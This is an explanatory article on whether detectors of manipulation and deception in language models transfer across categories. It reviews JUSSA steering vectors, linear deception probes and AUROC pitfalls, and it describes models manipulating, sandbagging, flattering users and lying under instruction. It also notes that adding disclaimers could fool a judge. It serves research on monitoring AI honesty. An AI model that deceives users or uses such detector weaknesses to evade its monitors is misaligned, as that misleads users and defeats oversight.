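# Do manipulation detectors trained on one category of manipulation work on others?

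## Manipulation categories, detectors and what transfer means

A manipulation detector is a program that scores how manipulative a piece of text is, based on either the text itself or the internal state of a language model that wrote or read it. Developers build most detectors from labelled examples that cover particular kinds, or categories, of manipulation, such as invented credentials, one-sided evidence, false claims that the experts agree, and artificial deadlines. The training category is the one the examples came from, and the test category is the one researchers test the detector on. Transfer is how well the detector works when the two differ. It matters because nobody can collect examples of every way to mislead a reader.

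### What counts as manipulation

In *But what is your honest answer?*, a study of how to detect manipulative answers from language models, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) treat manipulation as influence exerted for reasons other than truth-telling. By that definition, an answer can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a herbal supplement helps with insomnia, and three of the ten existing trials found a benefit. The chatbot describes those three correctly but leaves out the other seven. The reader comes away with a wrong picture of the evidence because the chatbot selected trials to recommend the supplement rather than to inform.

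Psychologists call this paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper distinguishes it from lying by omission (passively leaving out relevant information) and lying by commission (stating something false). Because paltering uses true statements, a detector that only checks facts would miss it. Selecting which facts to present is only one way to palter. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on older research into emphasis, framing, the order of arguments and the precision of numbers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) links training language models on human feedback to more frequent and more harmful paltering.

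Other definitions exist, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each fits some ordinary case poorly. For instance, a definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by deliberately saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Both statements give the same information, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the first.

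Researchers need a workable definition of manipulation to measure it in language models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. This excludes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options. Deception counts as one type of manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information so as to undermine an informed decision, and applies this definition to a model's outputs without any claim about its intentions.

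That last restriction points to a problem with the definition by reasons, since nobody can simply look up a language model's reasons. Experimenters often work around this by asking the same question twice, once with a plain prompt, which yields a base response, and once with an added instruction to manipulate, which yields a provoked response. They use the instruction as a proxy for the reason, so the label "manipulative" describes the prompt and not necessarily the text. If a model follows the instruction weakly, or uses a false dichotomy without being told to manipulate, the detector's training set contains a mislabelled example.

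A significant minority of philosophers hold that manipulative tactics are too varied for any single definition. If they are right, there is no reason to expect a detector trained on one tactic to work on another, beyond what the two have in common.

### Probes, steering vectors and judges

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. The activations hold a good deal of information about the text, and a very simple calculation can recover some of it.

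A linear probe is such a calculation. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, giving a score *w·h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read *h* at the last token of a text, at a layer somewhat less than halfway through the model. The developer uses labelled examples to choose weights that give manipulative texts high scores and honest ones low scores. A text classifier does a similar job using only the words, without the activations of the model that wrote them.

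A steering vector is also a list of numbers the same length as *h*, but the experimenter adds it to the activations while the model is running. The activations *h* become *h + av*, where *v* is the vector and *a* sets the strength, which changes what the model writes next. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) follow a common recipe. They subtract the activations for an unwanted answer from those for a wanted answer, then average the differences over many examples. Experimenters can also work from a single example, adjusting the vector until an honest answer becomes likely even under an instruction to manipulate.

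A steering vector changes what a model writes but doesn't produce a score, so it is not a detector. It helps detection only when a detector uses the changed text. Eshuijs and colleagues use an LLM judge as the detector. This second language model receives a question and a response and rates the response for manipulation from 0 to 10. Their method, JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), also gives the judge an answer that the original model wrote under an honesty-promoting steering vector. The judge rates both answers, but only the rating of the original answer counts.

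"Transfer" therefore means different things for probes and steering vectors. A probe fails to transfer when its weights do not separate manipulative texts from honest ones in the new category. A steering vector fails to transfer when it does not help the judge in that category. This can happen because the vector did not make the model's answer more honest, or because it did but the answer gave the judge no useful contrast. The judge is not trained on any category in this set-up, because it works from written instructions.

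Probes and steering vectors are both directions in the same activation space, and researchers often reuse a good probe for steering, but it can steer poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this the predict/control discrepancy and give a hypothetical example in which a layer copies information about the previous word into the activations for the current one. A probe could accurately recognise toxic text from the copy, while the model's next-word prediction depends mostly on the original. Removing the copy would then do little to make the output less toxic.

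There is also a statistical reason, which a model with two activations can illustrate. Suppose manipulative texts exceed honest ones by an average of 2 on the first activation and 1 on the second, and the activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear probe divides each difference by that activation's variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 4. It gives the second activation eight times as much weight, mainly because that activation is less noisy. Steering along those weights would barely change the first activation, where the two kinds of text differ most. Steering along the difference of averages, 2 and 1, would move the model from the typical honest state towards the typical manipulative one.

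Sadeghi and Becker tested directions across the full range between these two extremes in three language models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the finding applies to manipulation only by analogy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on the model's later computation. This improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Poor transfer of a steering vector is therefore not proof that a probe built from the same category would transfer poorly, or vice versa.

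### AUROC, and what pooling does to it

Most of the experiments report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulative text higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1.0 means the detector scores every manipulative text above every honest one, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest texts higher.

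For example, a detector might give three manipulative texts scores of 8, 6 and 3, and three honest texts scores of 4, 3 and 2. Of the nine manipulative-honest pairs, each counts as 1 if the manipulative text scores higher and 0.5 if the two tie. The manipulative texts scoring 8 and 6 score higher than all three honest texts, which adds 6. The one scoring 3 is higher than the 2, tied with the 3 and lower than the 4, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is 7.5 divided by 9, or about 0.83.

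Researchers can summarize results from several categories with one AUROC in two ways. They can compute an AUROC within each category and take the average, or pool all the texts and compute a single AUROC. The two results can differ a lot. Suppose that in category A the honest text scores 1 and the manipulative one 3, while in category B the honest text scores 4 and the manipulative one 6. Each category has an AUROC of 1.0, so the average is 1.0. Pooling adds two comparisons across categories. B's manipulative text (6) scores higher than A's honest text (1), but A's manipulative text (3) scores lower than B's honest text (4). The manipulative text scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

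The detector ranks the texts within each category perfectly, yet no single cut-off works for both categories. As categories are added, comparisons across them quickly outnumber those within them. With nine categories of equal size, only one pair in nine lies within a category. In Eshuijs and colleagues' study, a GPT-4.1 judge that rated single responses averaged 0.893 within categories and 0.846 on the pooled texts. Which figure is relevant depends on the use. For someone screening a mixed stream of text with one cut-off, the pooled figure is the relevant one, because the texts arrive without category labels.

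Pooling categories can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose category A contains nine honest texts and one manipulative text, all scoring 1, and category B contains one honest text and nine manipulative texts, all scoring 4. The scores are identical within each category, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both, but the pooled AUROC is 0.90 because the detector recognises which category a text belongs to. Using equal numbers of honest and manipulative texts in every category prevents this particular problem.

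### Reading a transfer table

Each cell of a transfer table gives the AUROC of a detector trained on the row's category and tested on the column's. On the diagonal, the two categories are the same, and the figures mean little unless the test uses fresh texts. The numbers below are invented.

| Training category | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
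| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A category's row shows how good a source of training examples it is, and its column shows how easy it is to detect. Category B is a poor source, since the detector trained on it scores only 0.60 and 0.55 on the other categories, but it is easy to detect, with every detector in the table scoring at least 0.80 on it. Category C is a good source, since the detector trained on it works well on A and B, but it is hard to detect, with no detector scoring above 0.70 on it. People easily confuse the two properties, and a statement such as "category B does badly" could refer to either. A poor source calls for other training examples, whereas a category that is hard to detect may call for another kind of detector.

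Many studies do not publish the whole table. Eshuijs and colleagues give one AUROC for each training category, pooled across the test categories. Readers can use this figure to identify training categories that transfer poorly, but they cannot tell from it which test categories caused a low score or how hard the training category itself is to detect.

A low score in a single cell is also ambiguous, since it may come from a poor source detector or a hard target category. Sadeghi and Becker use a ratio that helps to separate the two, although they apply it to probes transferred between language models rather than between categories. The ratio is the transferred probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the AUROC of the target's own probe minus 0.5. In the table above, A's detector scores 0.65 on C and C's own detector scores only 0.70, so the ratio is 0.15 divided by 0.20, or 0.75. A's detector therefore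 keeps most of the above-chance performance that C's own detector achieves. B's detector scores 0.60 on A, where A's own detector scores 0.95, so the ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.45, or about 0.22. The two raw scores are similar, but the score on C is low mainly because C is a hard target, while the score on A is low mainly because B is a poor source.

Tan and colleagues define a comparable quantity for steering vectors, called relative steerability. It is the effect of a vector from one setting when applied in another, divided by the effect of the second setting's own vector. Their settings were different prompts for the same behaviour. They also found that a vector can have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, which a ratio of averages does not show.

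Both ratios use the target category's own detector or vector as the standard, which can itself be faulty. If the examples from a category are bad, the detector built from them will do poorly even on that category, and the category will look hard to detect when it is not. The other cells in the column can be used to check for this. If detectors from other categories score 0.85 on a category whose own detector scores 0.60, the ratio is 3.5, and the problem is the training examples.

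## Steering vectors built from one example of one category

Eshuijs and colleagues trained nine steering vectors, each on a single example from a different manipulation category, and measured how much each vector helped an LLM judge on texts from all nine categories. The texts came from their manipulation dataset, which has 40 questions per category. The best vector raised the judge's pooled AUROC from 0.846 to 0.911, while the worst did not raise it.

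### How JUSSA makes an honest alternative

Suppose a user asks about back pain, and the experimenter adds an instruction that tells the model to pose as a doctor. The model's usual response would contain a false credential. To build a steering vector, the experimenter takes an honest answer to the same question and searches for a vector that makes the model likely to give that answer despite the instruction. JUSSA adds the vector to the activations at layer 10. The search minimises this loss:

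*L(v) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; v)*

Here *v* is the steering vector, *x* is the prompt including the instruction to manipulate, and *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the honest answer. *P* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the honest answer, with *v* added at layer 10. The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3.0 to the loss, and raising that probability to 0.9 reduces this to about 0.1. The model's weights stay fixed, so the search changes only the numbers in *v*.

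The formula gives a better score to any change that makes this particular answer more likely, including changes of tone, length or format, and it has no term for honesty.

The idea of training on one example comes from Dunefsky and Cohan, who found in 2025 that such vectors could generalise well for several safety-related behaviours. Eshuijs and colleagues aim to use the vectors to give the judge a better comparison. They do not try to make a deployed model more honest, since the model might eventually learn to work around the steering.

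The model answers each new prompt a second time with the vector added, and the judge reads the original response next to this alternative. Eshuijs and colleagues generate alternatives for both base and provoked responses. Steering should change an honest answer only a little and a manipulative one a lot, so the judge can use the difference between the two texts as evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks how to improve their academic essay writing, and the provoked response enthusiastically promotes AI assistance. The judge gave this response 3 out of 10 for manipulation when shown it alone, and 7 when also shown the honest alternative.

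The first version of the study also tried the method on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The model gave feedback on 300 poems, with and without the added sentence "I really like this poem". GPT-4.1-nano, a small model used as the judge, correctly identified the sycophantic feedback 42% of the time when it saw one response and 77% when it also saw a steered alternative. It reached 89% when it could compare the actual responses to the two prompts. The 89% is a rough ceiling, because the steered alternative is a substitute for the model's response to a neutral prompt, which isn't available outside an experiment.

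### Results with the false-credentials vector

For their main results on manipulation, Eshuijs and colleagues used the vector trained on a false-credentials example. The mean AUROC within categories rose from 0.893 to 0.946 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and from 0.859 to 0.929 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both judges therefore put about half as many pairs in the wrong order as before.

The weakest judge in the study did worse with the alternative than without it. A comparison gives the judge more to weigh, and a judge that can't recognise what makes the alternative more honest may be distracted by it. GPT-4.1-nano's result on the poems shows that small judges don't always do worse with an alternative, but flattery about a poem is much easier to spot than a missing trial in a summary of medical evidence.

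These averages are good evidence that one example can help in categories other than its own. But they all use the same vector, so they cannot show whether the choice of example matters.

### Nine vectors compared

Eshuijs and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a vector from each of nine categories. The table gives the pooled AUROC over the 360 base and 360 provoked responses, along with results for two controls. In the first control, they prompted the model to be honest and showed the judge its answer. In the second, resampling, the model answered again without a vector.

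| What produced the alternative | Pooled AUROC | Change from judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| False-credentials vector | 0.911 | +0.065 |
| Emotional-manipulation vector | 0.904 | +0.058 |
| Strategic-omission vector | 0.900 | +0.054 |
| Assistant-self-interest vector | 0.899 | +0.053 |
| Manufactured-scarcity vector | 0.889 | +0.043 |
| Artificial-time-pressure vector | 0.883 | +0.037 |
| Request to be honest, no vector | 0.876 | +0.030 |
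| Hidden-premises vector | 0.872 | +0.026 |
| Cherry-picked-evidence vector | 0.855 | +0.009 |
| Manufactured-consensus vector | 0.846 | 0.000 |
| No alternative (judge alone) | 0.846 | |
| Resampling, no vector | 0.778 | −0.068 |

Eight of the nine vectors improved on the judge alone, so the vectors usually transferred to some extent. The figure for the false-credentials vector is 0.911 here rather than 0.946 because it is pooled.

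The request to be honest is harder to beat, and only six of the nine vectors do better. The nine vectors average 0.884, which is 0.008 above the request, so a developer who picked a category at random would gain very little over asking the model to be honest. Asking is also much easier, because it works through an ordinary chat interface, while steering requires access to the model's activations. Steering is worthwhile mainly with the best few vectors, and a developer needs a way to identify those in advance.

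The drop to 0.778 under resampling shows that an unsteered second answer makes the judge less accurate. When the prompt contains an instruction to manipulate, a fresh answer will usually be manipulative as well, and the judge probably finds each less suspicious next to the other. The zero in the manufactured-consensus row means that the vector did no better than showing the judge no second answer. But it did 0.068 better than showing an unsteered one, so it must have changed the text in some useful way. That improvement was only large enough to offset the harm from adding a second answer.

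The scores show no obvious pattern across categories. Eshuijs and colleagues group false credentials, hidden premises and manufactured consensus together as misleading claims, yet this group produced both the best vector and the worst. Strategic omission and cherry-picked evidence are similar because both mislead by leaving facts out, but their vectors scored 0.900 and 0.855. If similarity between categories determined how well a vector transfers, these two should have scored about the same.

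It is also surprising that false credentials did best, because its labels were doubtful. In the first version of the study, it was one of three categories in which judges gave inconsistent verdicts even when they saw the base and provoked responses side by side, partly because some base responses were already manipulative. Such a category can still supply a good vector because training needs only one clear example from it.

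### What the pooled figures leave out

Each vector's test included its own training category, so none of the nine figures measures transfer alone. With nine categories of equal size, 17 of every 81 comparisons (about 21%) involve at least one text from the training category. Even if the judge had ranked all of those correctly, the false-credentials vector would need an AUROC of about 0.887 on the remaining comparisons to reach 0.911 overall, so most of its success must have come from other categories. The same calculation gives 0.838 for the hidden-premises vector, which is below the judge's overall score without any alternative. That vector's whole gain could therefore have come from its own category.

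Without a separate result for each pair of training and test categories, a vector that helps moderately in every category looks the same as one that helps greatly in six and does harm in three. The second would be risky to use on its own, but it could be useful to a developer who combined several vectors.

### Sampling error

Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is roughly how much the figure would vary if researchers drew a new sample of texts of the same size:

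*SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn}*

*A* is the AUROC, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of manipulative and honest texts. *Q₁* is the probability that two random manipulative texts both score higher than one random honest text. *Q₂* is the probability that one random manipulative text scores higher than two random honest ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate *Q₁* as *A/(2 − A)* and *Q₂* as *2A²/(1 + A)*. For an AUROC of 0.85, these are 0.739 and 0.781. With 360 texts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.014, so a 95% interval extends nearly 0.03 in either direction.

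This is only a rough estimate. The formula treats the texts as independent, but each provoked response answers the same question as a base response. It also assumes that no two texts receive the same score, but a judge scoring from 0 to 10 will produce many ties. Ties alone may not matter much. For ratings of 109 CT images on a five-point scale, with many ties, Hanley and McNeil got a standard error of 0.032 by direct calculation and 0.031 from the approximation.

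The standard error of the difference between two scores depends on both scores. If the false-credentials vector and the judge alone had been tested on separate sets of texts, the gap of 0.065 between them would be about 3.5 times its standard error. But all the scores came from the same texts, so unusually hard questions would lower them together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a correction for this correlation, which makes the standard error of the difference smaller and the comparison more sensitive. The gain from the best vector is therefore very unlikely to be due to the particular texts in the test.

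The smaller differences are much less certain. The top four vectors are within 0.012 of each other. The artificial-time-pressure vector beat the request to be honest by 0.007, and the hidden-premises vector fell short of it by 0.004, so the number of vectors that beat the request could easily have been five or seven out of nine instead of six. Even the false-credentials vector's lead of 0.035 over the request is only about twice its standard error before the correction. That vector is also the best of nine, which makes a lucky result more likely.

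### One example per category

The standard error covers only variation in the test texts. Eshuijs and colleagues trained on only one example per category and report no repeated runs. A different false-credentials example would have produced a different vector, so the table ranks nine examples at least as much as nine categories. The gap between strategic omission and cherry-picked evidence, 0.045, is more than twice its standard error without the correction, so it is probably a real difference between those two vectors. It is unknown whether the gap would remain with different examples.

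Some variation is likely because a steering vector has many free parameters and a single short answer does little to determine them, so many different vectors could achieve a low loss. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports direct evidence of this from another task, in which a vector had to make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real city. Vectors trained on the same data with different random seeds pointed in noticeably different directions.

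Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well overall, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others. If the same holds for manipulation, the choice of category may matter more than the choice of example. But Braun averaged over many examples to build each vector, which smooths out the peculiarities of any one of them, and JUSSA does not.

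*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) uses the same one-example approach to reduce invented details in vision-language models' descriptions of images. Because one example may not be enough to reach a good solution in a limited number of training steps, the method adds a term to the loss that pulls the search towards a more promising region. This improved performance substantially. JUSSA might benefit from a similar term, but the one used here compares an image with a reconstruction of it, so it would not work on text without changes.

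The missing experiment, which is fairly simple, is to train ten vectors per category, each from a different example, and score each vector on the other eight categories. This would show how much of the spread lies between categories and how much lies within them. If the spread within categories were as wide as the spread in the table, advice such as "train on false credentials" would be worthless, and a developer would do better to train several vectors and keep the one that works best on a validation set.

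### The general unreliability of steering vectors

Doubts about how far steering vectors generalise predate JUSSA. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's stated traits and opinions. A vector's effect varied greatly from one question to the next, even among questions of the kind used to make it. In many of the less steerable datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs.

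Part of the cause was that the vectors had picked up irrelevant features. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the desired answer was labelled "A", and for others when it was labelled "B". Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels in the training data to prevent this, so balancing the examples is not always enough, and it is impossible with only one example.

Tan and colleagues' results on new prompts were more encouraging. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under an altered one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relationship was weak. Conditions are less favourable for JUSSA, because an instruction to invent a deadline and an instruction to invent a credential make a model behave quite differently,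 and the vector also has to work on prompts with no such instruction. The behaviour being steered changes too, whereas Tan and colleagues changed only the prompt.

More training data does not necessarily fix poor transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) optimised a steering vector for a synthetic number task with 48,000 training examples. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones. Although the task has little in common with manipulation, the result clearly shows that a vector can pass an ordinary test on new examples and still not transfer.

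In Braun's thesis, two properties of the training data predicted how reliable steering would be across 36 datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between wanted and unwanted answers pointed in similar directions across training examples, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A developer with one example cannot check whether the differences point in similar directions, but this could be checked on JUSSA's dataset, which has 40 questions in each category. The results might explain why some categories produced better vectors than others.

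An unreliable vector can still be useful to a judge, because AUROC measures performance over many texts and a vector that produces a good alternative most of the time will raise it. But the resampling control suggests that a judge can do worse with a poor alternative than with none. Someone who relied on JUSSA's verdict about a single important response would not know whether steering had worked on that response unless they checked the alternative themselves.

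### Honesty or style

Eshuijs and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a general honesty effect. A vector trained against one kind of manipulation also helped against other kinds, which would be surprising if it only suppressed one tactic. They also compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. Steering made provoked responses more similar to base responses, and the steered responses resembled each other whether or not the prompt had told the model to manipulate.

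They also raise another possible explanation, that the vector carries a style. A model's honest answers often contain disclaimers and phrases like "I am an AI", and a vector that made these more common would lower the loss whether or not it made the model more honest in any other way. Such a vector could still help the judge. Suppose base responses tend to include disclaimers and provoked responses tend to leave them out, because a confident tone suits most kinds of manipulation. An alternative response full of disclaimers would then look more like a base response than a provoked one, and the judge would give the provoked response a higher score. This would work in every category with the same difference in tone, so good transfer across categories does not by itself favour the honesty explanation.

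Neither the embedding results nor the success of the false-credentials vector settles whether a disclaimer style explains the gains. Embeddings also reflect style. The lie in the false-credentials category is about who is speaking, so the natural honest reply is to say that the speaker is an AI with no qualifications. If a disclaimer style explains the gains, we would expect this category to come first. The strategic-omission vector, which scored nearly as well at 0.900, is harder to explain this way, because the honest answer there needs to supply the missing facts, and a disclaimer would not. This is some evidence that style is not the full explanation, but it is weak because it comes from one vector built from one example, and the honest answer in that example may have contained disclaimers too.

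The distinction matters most for texts unlike those in the dataset. A skilled manipulator can easily add disclaimers to a misleading answer, and a judge that treats missing disclaimers as a sign of manipulation would be easier to fool. Researchers could test for this by removing disclaimers and references to being an AI from all the texts before the judge reads them, or by training a vector only to add disclaimers. If the gains disappeared in the first test, or appeared in full in the second, the effect would be mostly stylistic.

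### Other models and newer judges

Eshuijs and colleagues designed their prompts around Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. They replicated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, which addresses the concern that JUSSA depends on a quirk of one model. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama-2 were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77), which gives some reason to expect effects to carry over between models. They concluded that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model.

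How much a judge can gain still depends on which model wrote the text. When Eshuijs and colleagues tried an older Llama chat model on the poems, it answered "Wow." to almost every prompt containing "I really like this poem" and rarely to others. A judge could notice that pattern without seeing an honest alternative. Other models might refuse to manipulate at all, which would leave nothing to detect. A fair test therefore requires prompts that suit the model, which makes results from different models hard to compare.

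The choice of judges is a more serious gap. Eshuijs and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, but no judge released in 2026. A more capable judge should make better use of an honest alternative, since the weakest judge in the study did worse when given one. But it should also make fewer mistakes when it reads a response alone, which would leave fewer for the alternative to correct.

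## Probes matched to 16 types of deception

The nine-vector comparison tested steering, so it provides little evidence about how well a probe transfers. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 types of deception, such as concealment and exaggeration, and tested them on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses. The best type-specific probe for each dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for a generic deception probe. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They advise developers to build probes for the deception they most fear instead of looking for a universal detector. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the two averages suggest, because the best probe for each dataset was chosen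 after seeing the results.

### Training an instruction-pair probe

The generic probe follows a 2025 method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on simple factual statements, each paired with an honest and a dishonest instruction. The probe detected much more elaborate deception, with AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test of ability). But it also flagged some honest responses as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

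Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger version of the model that Eshuijs and colleagues steered. Take the statement "The blue whale is the largest mammal". It appears once under a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once under a prompt that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. In both cases the experimenters insert the statement as the model's reply, so the model doesn't write it. They record the activations at layer 20 for each of the reply's *T* tokens, drop the last five tokens and average the rest:

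*h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_(T−5)) / (T − 5)*

After rescaling each activation to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they fit a logistic regression, which converts the probe's score into a probability that the prompt was the deceptive one:

*P(deceptive prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h̄ + b)))*

Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make this probability high for examples with the deceptive prompt and low for the others. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting the quirks of a few hundred short examples.

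Dropping the last five tokens removes the words that determine whether the statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", the next word could still be "largest" or "smallest". Natarajan and colleagues want the probe to rely on the state that the instruction produces in the model, which they call deceptive intent, rather than on the statement's truth. Each statement appears under both instructions, so its truth alone could not reveal the label. But if the ending were included, the probe might detect whether the statement obeys the instruction, which a true statement does not do after an instruction to deceive.

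The label in this training set records only which instruction the model received. No example contains a lie that the model chose to tell. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that when the system prompt predicts the label perfectly, such data can't show whether a probe tracks truth or just the difference between the prompts.

### From a list of words to 16 prompt pairs

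Natarajan and colleagues credit their list of types to the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a book on human performance with two chapters on deception. One chapter describes a study in which 180 American undergraduates sorted 46 everyday words for deception into groups. The researchers inferred six broad kinds: playings, fictions, lies, crimes, masks and unlies. The National Research Council reanalysed ratings of the same words and found that two dimensions, harmfulness and covertness, captured most of the differences. Groupings like these describe how people think about deception, and there is no particular reason for a language model's activations to follow them.

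Six of the 16 types involve saying something untrue or made up (overt lie, white lie, hoax, false alarm, forgery and counterfeit). Four involve holding something back or sidestepping the question (concealment, partial truth, evasion and trick). Three involve claiming more knowledge, certainty or authority than the model has (pretense, bluff and impersonation). The last three are exaggeration, pressure dishonesty (giving the convenient answer) and backstab (telling listeners what they want to hear). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one honest and one dishonest prompt for each type, general enough to go with any factual statement. For exaggeration, the honest prompt asks for facts without embellishment, and the dishonest one asks the model to make things sound more impressive than they are. For concealment, the honest prompt asks for openness about the basis of a claim, and the dishonest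 one tells the model to hide how it knows things or to omit context.

Claude also wrote two sets of pairs for comparison. Seven control pairs cover behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play and protecting privacy. Another 34 pairs vary the wording of a plain honest/dishonest contrast without naming a type of deception, for example by repeating "Be honest" several times.

The statements are the same for every prompt pair. A probe for partial truth is therefore trained on a model reading, for example, the opening of a sentence about blue whales after being instructed to leave things out. The training data contains no misleading half-truths.

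### Which choices matter in training

To decide where to focus, Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, factual statements, layer and tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to measure how much each choice contributed to the spread in the probes' scores. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the factual statements for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% was unexplained.

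They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. A probe for overt lies should recognise the intention to lie whether the lie concerns whales or historical dates, so changing the facts should matter little. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the explanation that the probes mostly detect the prompt. One of the alternative training sets contained no statements, only the chat's formatting tokens, yet the choice of training set made very little difference.

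The probes recognise more than the wording of their training prompts, since the generic one scored 0.984 on a dataset of new conversations in which the model tries to convince a user of a claim. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests that they may be detecting instructions to deceive. It found that a related kind of probe responded to whether a model was operating under deceptive instructions, even when the model's answer was correct. Such a probe could warn that someone has told a model to deceive, but it could not tell a successful deception from a failed one.

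The shares of variance also depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. The prompt's share would probably have been much smaller if the prompts had differed by one word and the training texts had ranged from encyclopaedia entries to sales calls. The 12 training sets varied in logical structure, including causal chains, negations and hedged claims, but none contained a realistic conversation. Their 2.5% share therefore doesn't rule out that richer examples of deception would help. None of the token choices kept the whole statement, so the 0.6% share for token choice doesn't show whether leaving out the last five tokens matters.

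### Results on ten datasets

Gemma-2-9B-IT itself wrote the test responses, in scenarios from earlier studies. Five of the ten datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model stays truthful when it has an incentive to lie. The table shows the average over all ten datasets and the results for the five with the clearest published figures.

| Test dataset | Generic probe | Best type-specific probe | Gain |
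|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 | +0.001 |
| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | +0.059 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | +0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | +0.139 |
| MASK, lying about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | +0.323 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 | +0.108 |

Every dataset had at least one type-specific probe that beat the generic one, but three datasets account for well over half of the total gain. The other seven gained about 0.065 AUROC on average. Natarajan and colleagues also report a 20.5% improvement, which is the average of the percentage gains on each dataset and is pulled up by the 86% gain on known facts. The average AUROC rose by about 16%.

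The best single probe averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets, only 0.032 above the generic probe. This figure applies to someone who wants one detector and doesn't know which type of deception to expect. The experimenters chose the probe using 50 responses from each of three datasets, none of them from MASK. The generic probe already scored 0.984 on one of the three, which left little room for better probes to stand out there. Including MASK in the selection set might have identified a stronger universal probe.

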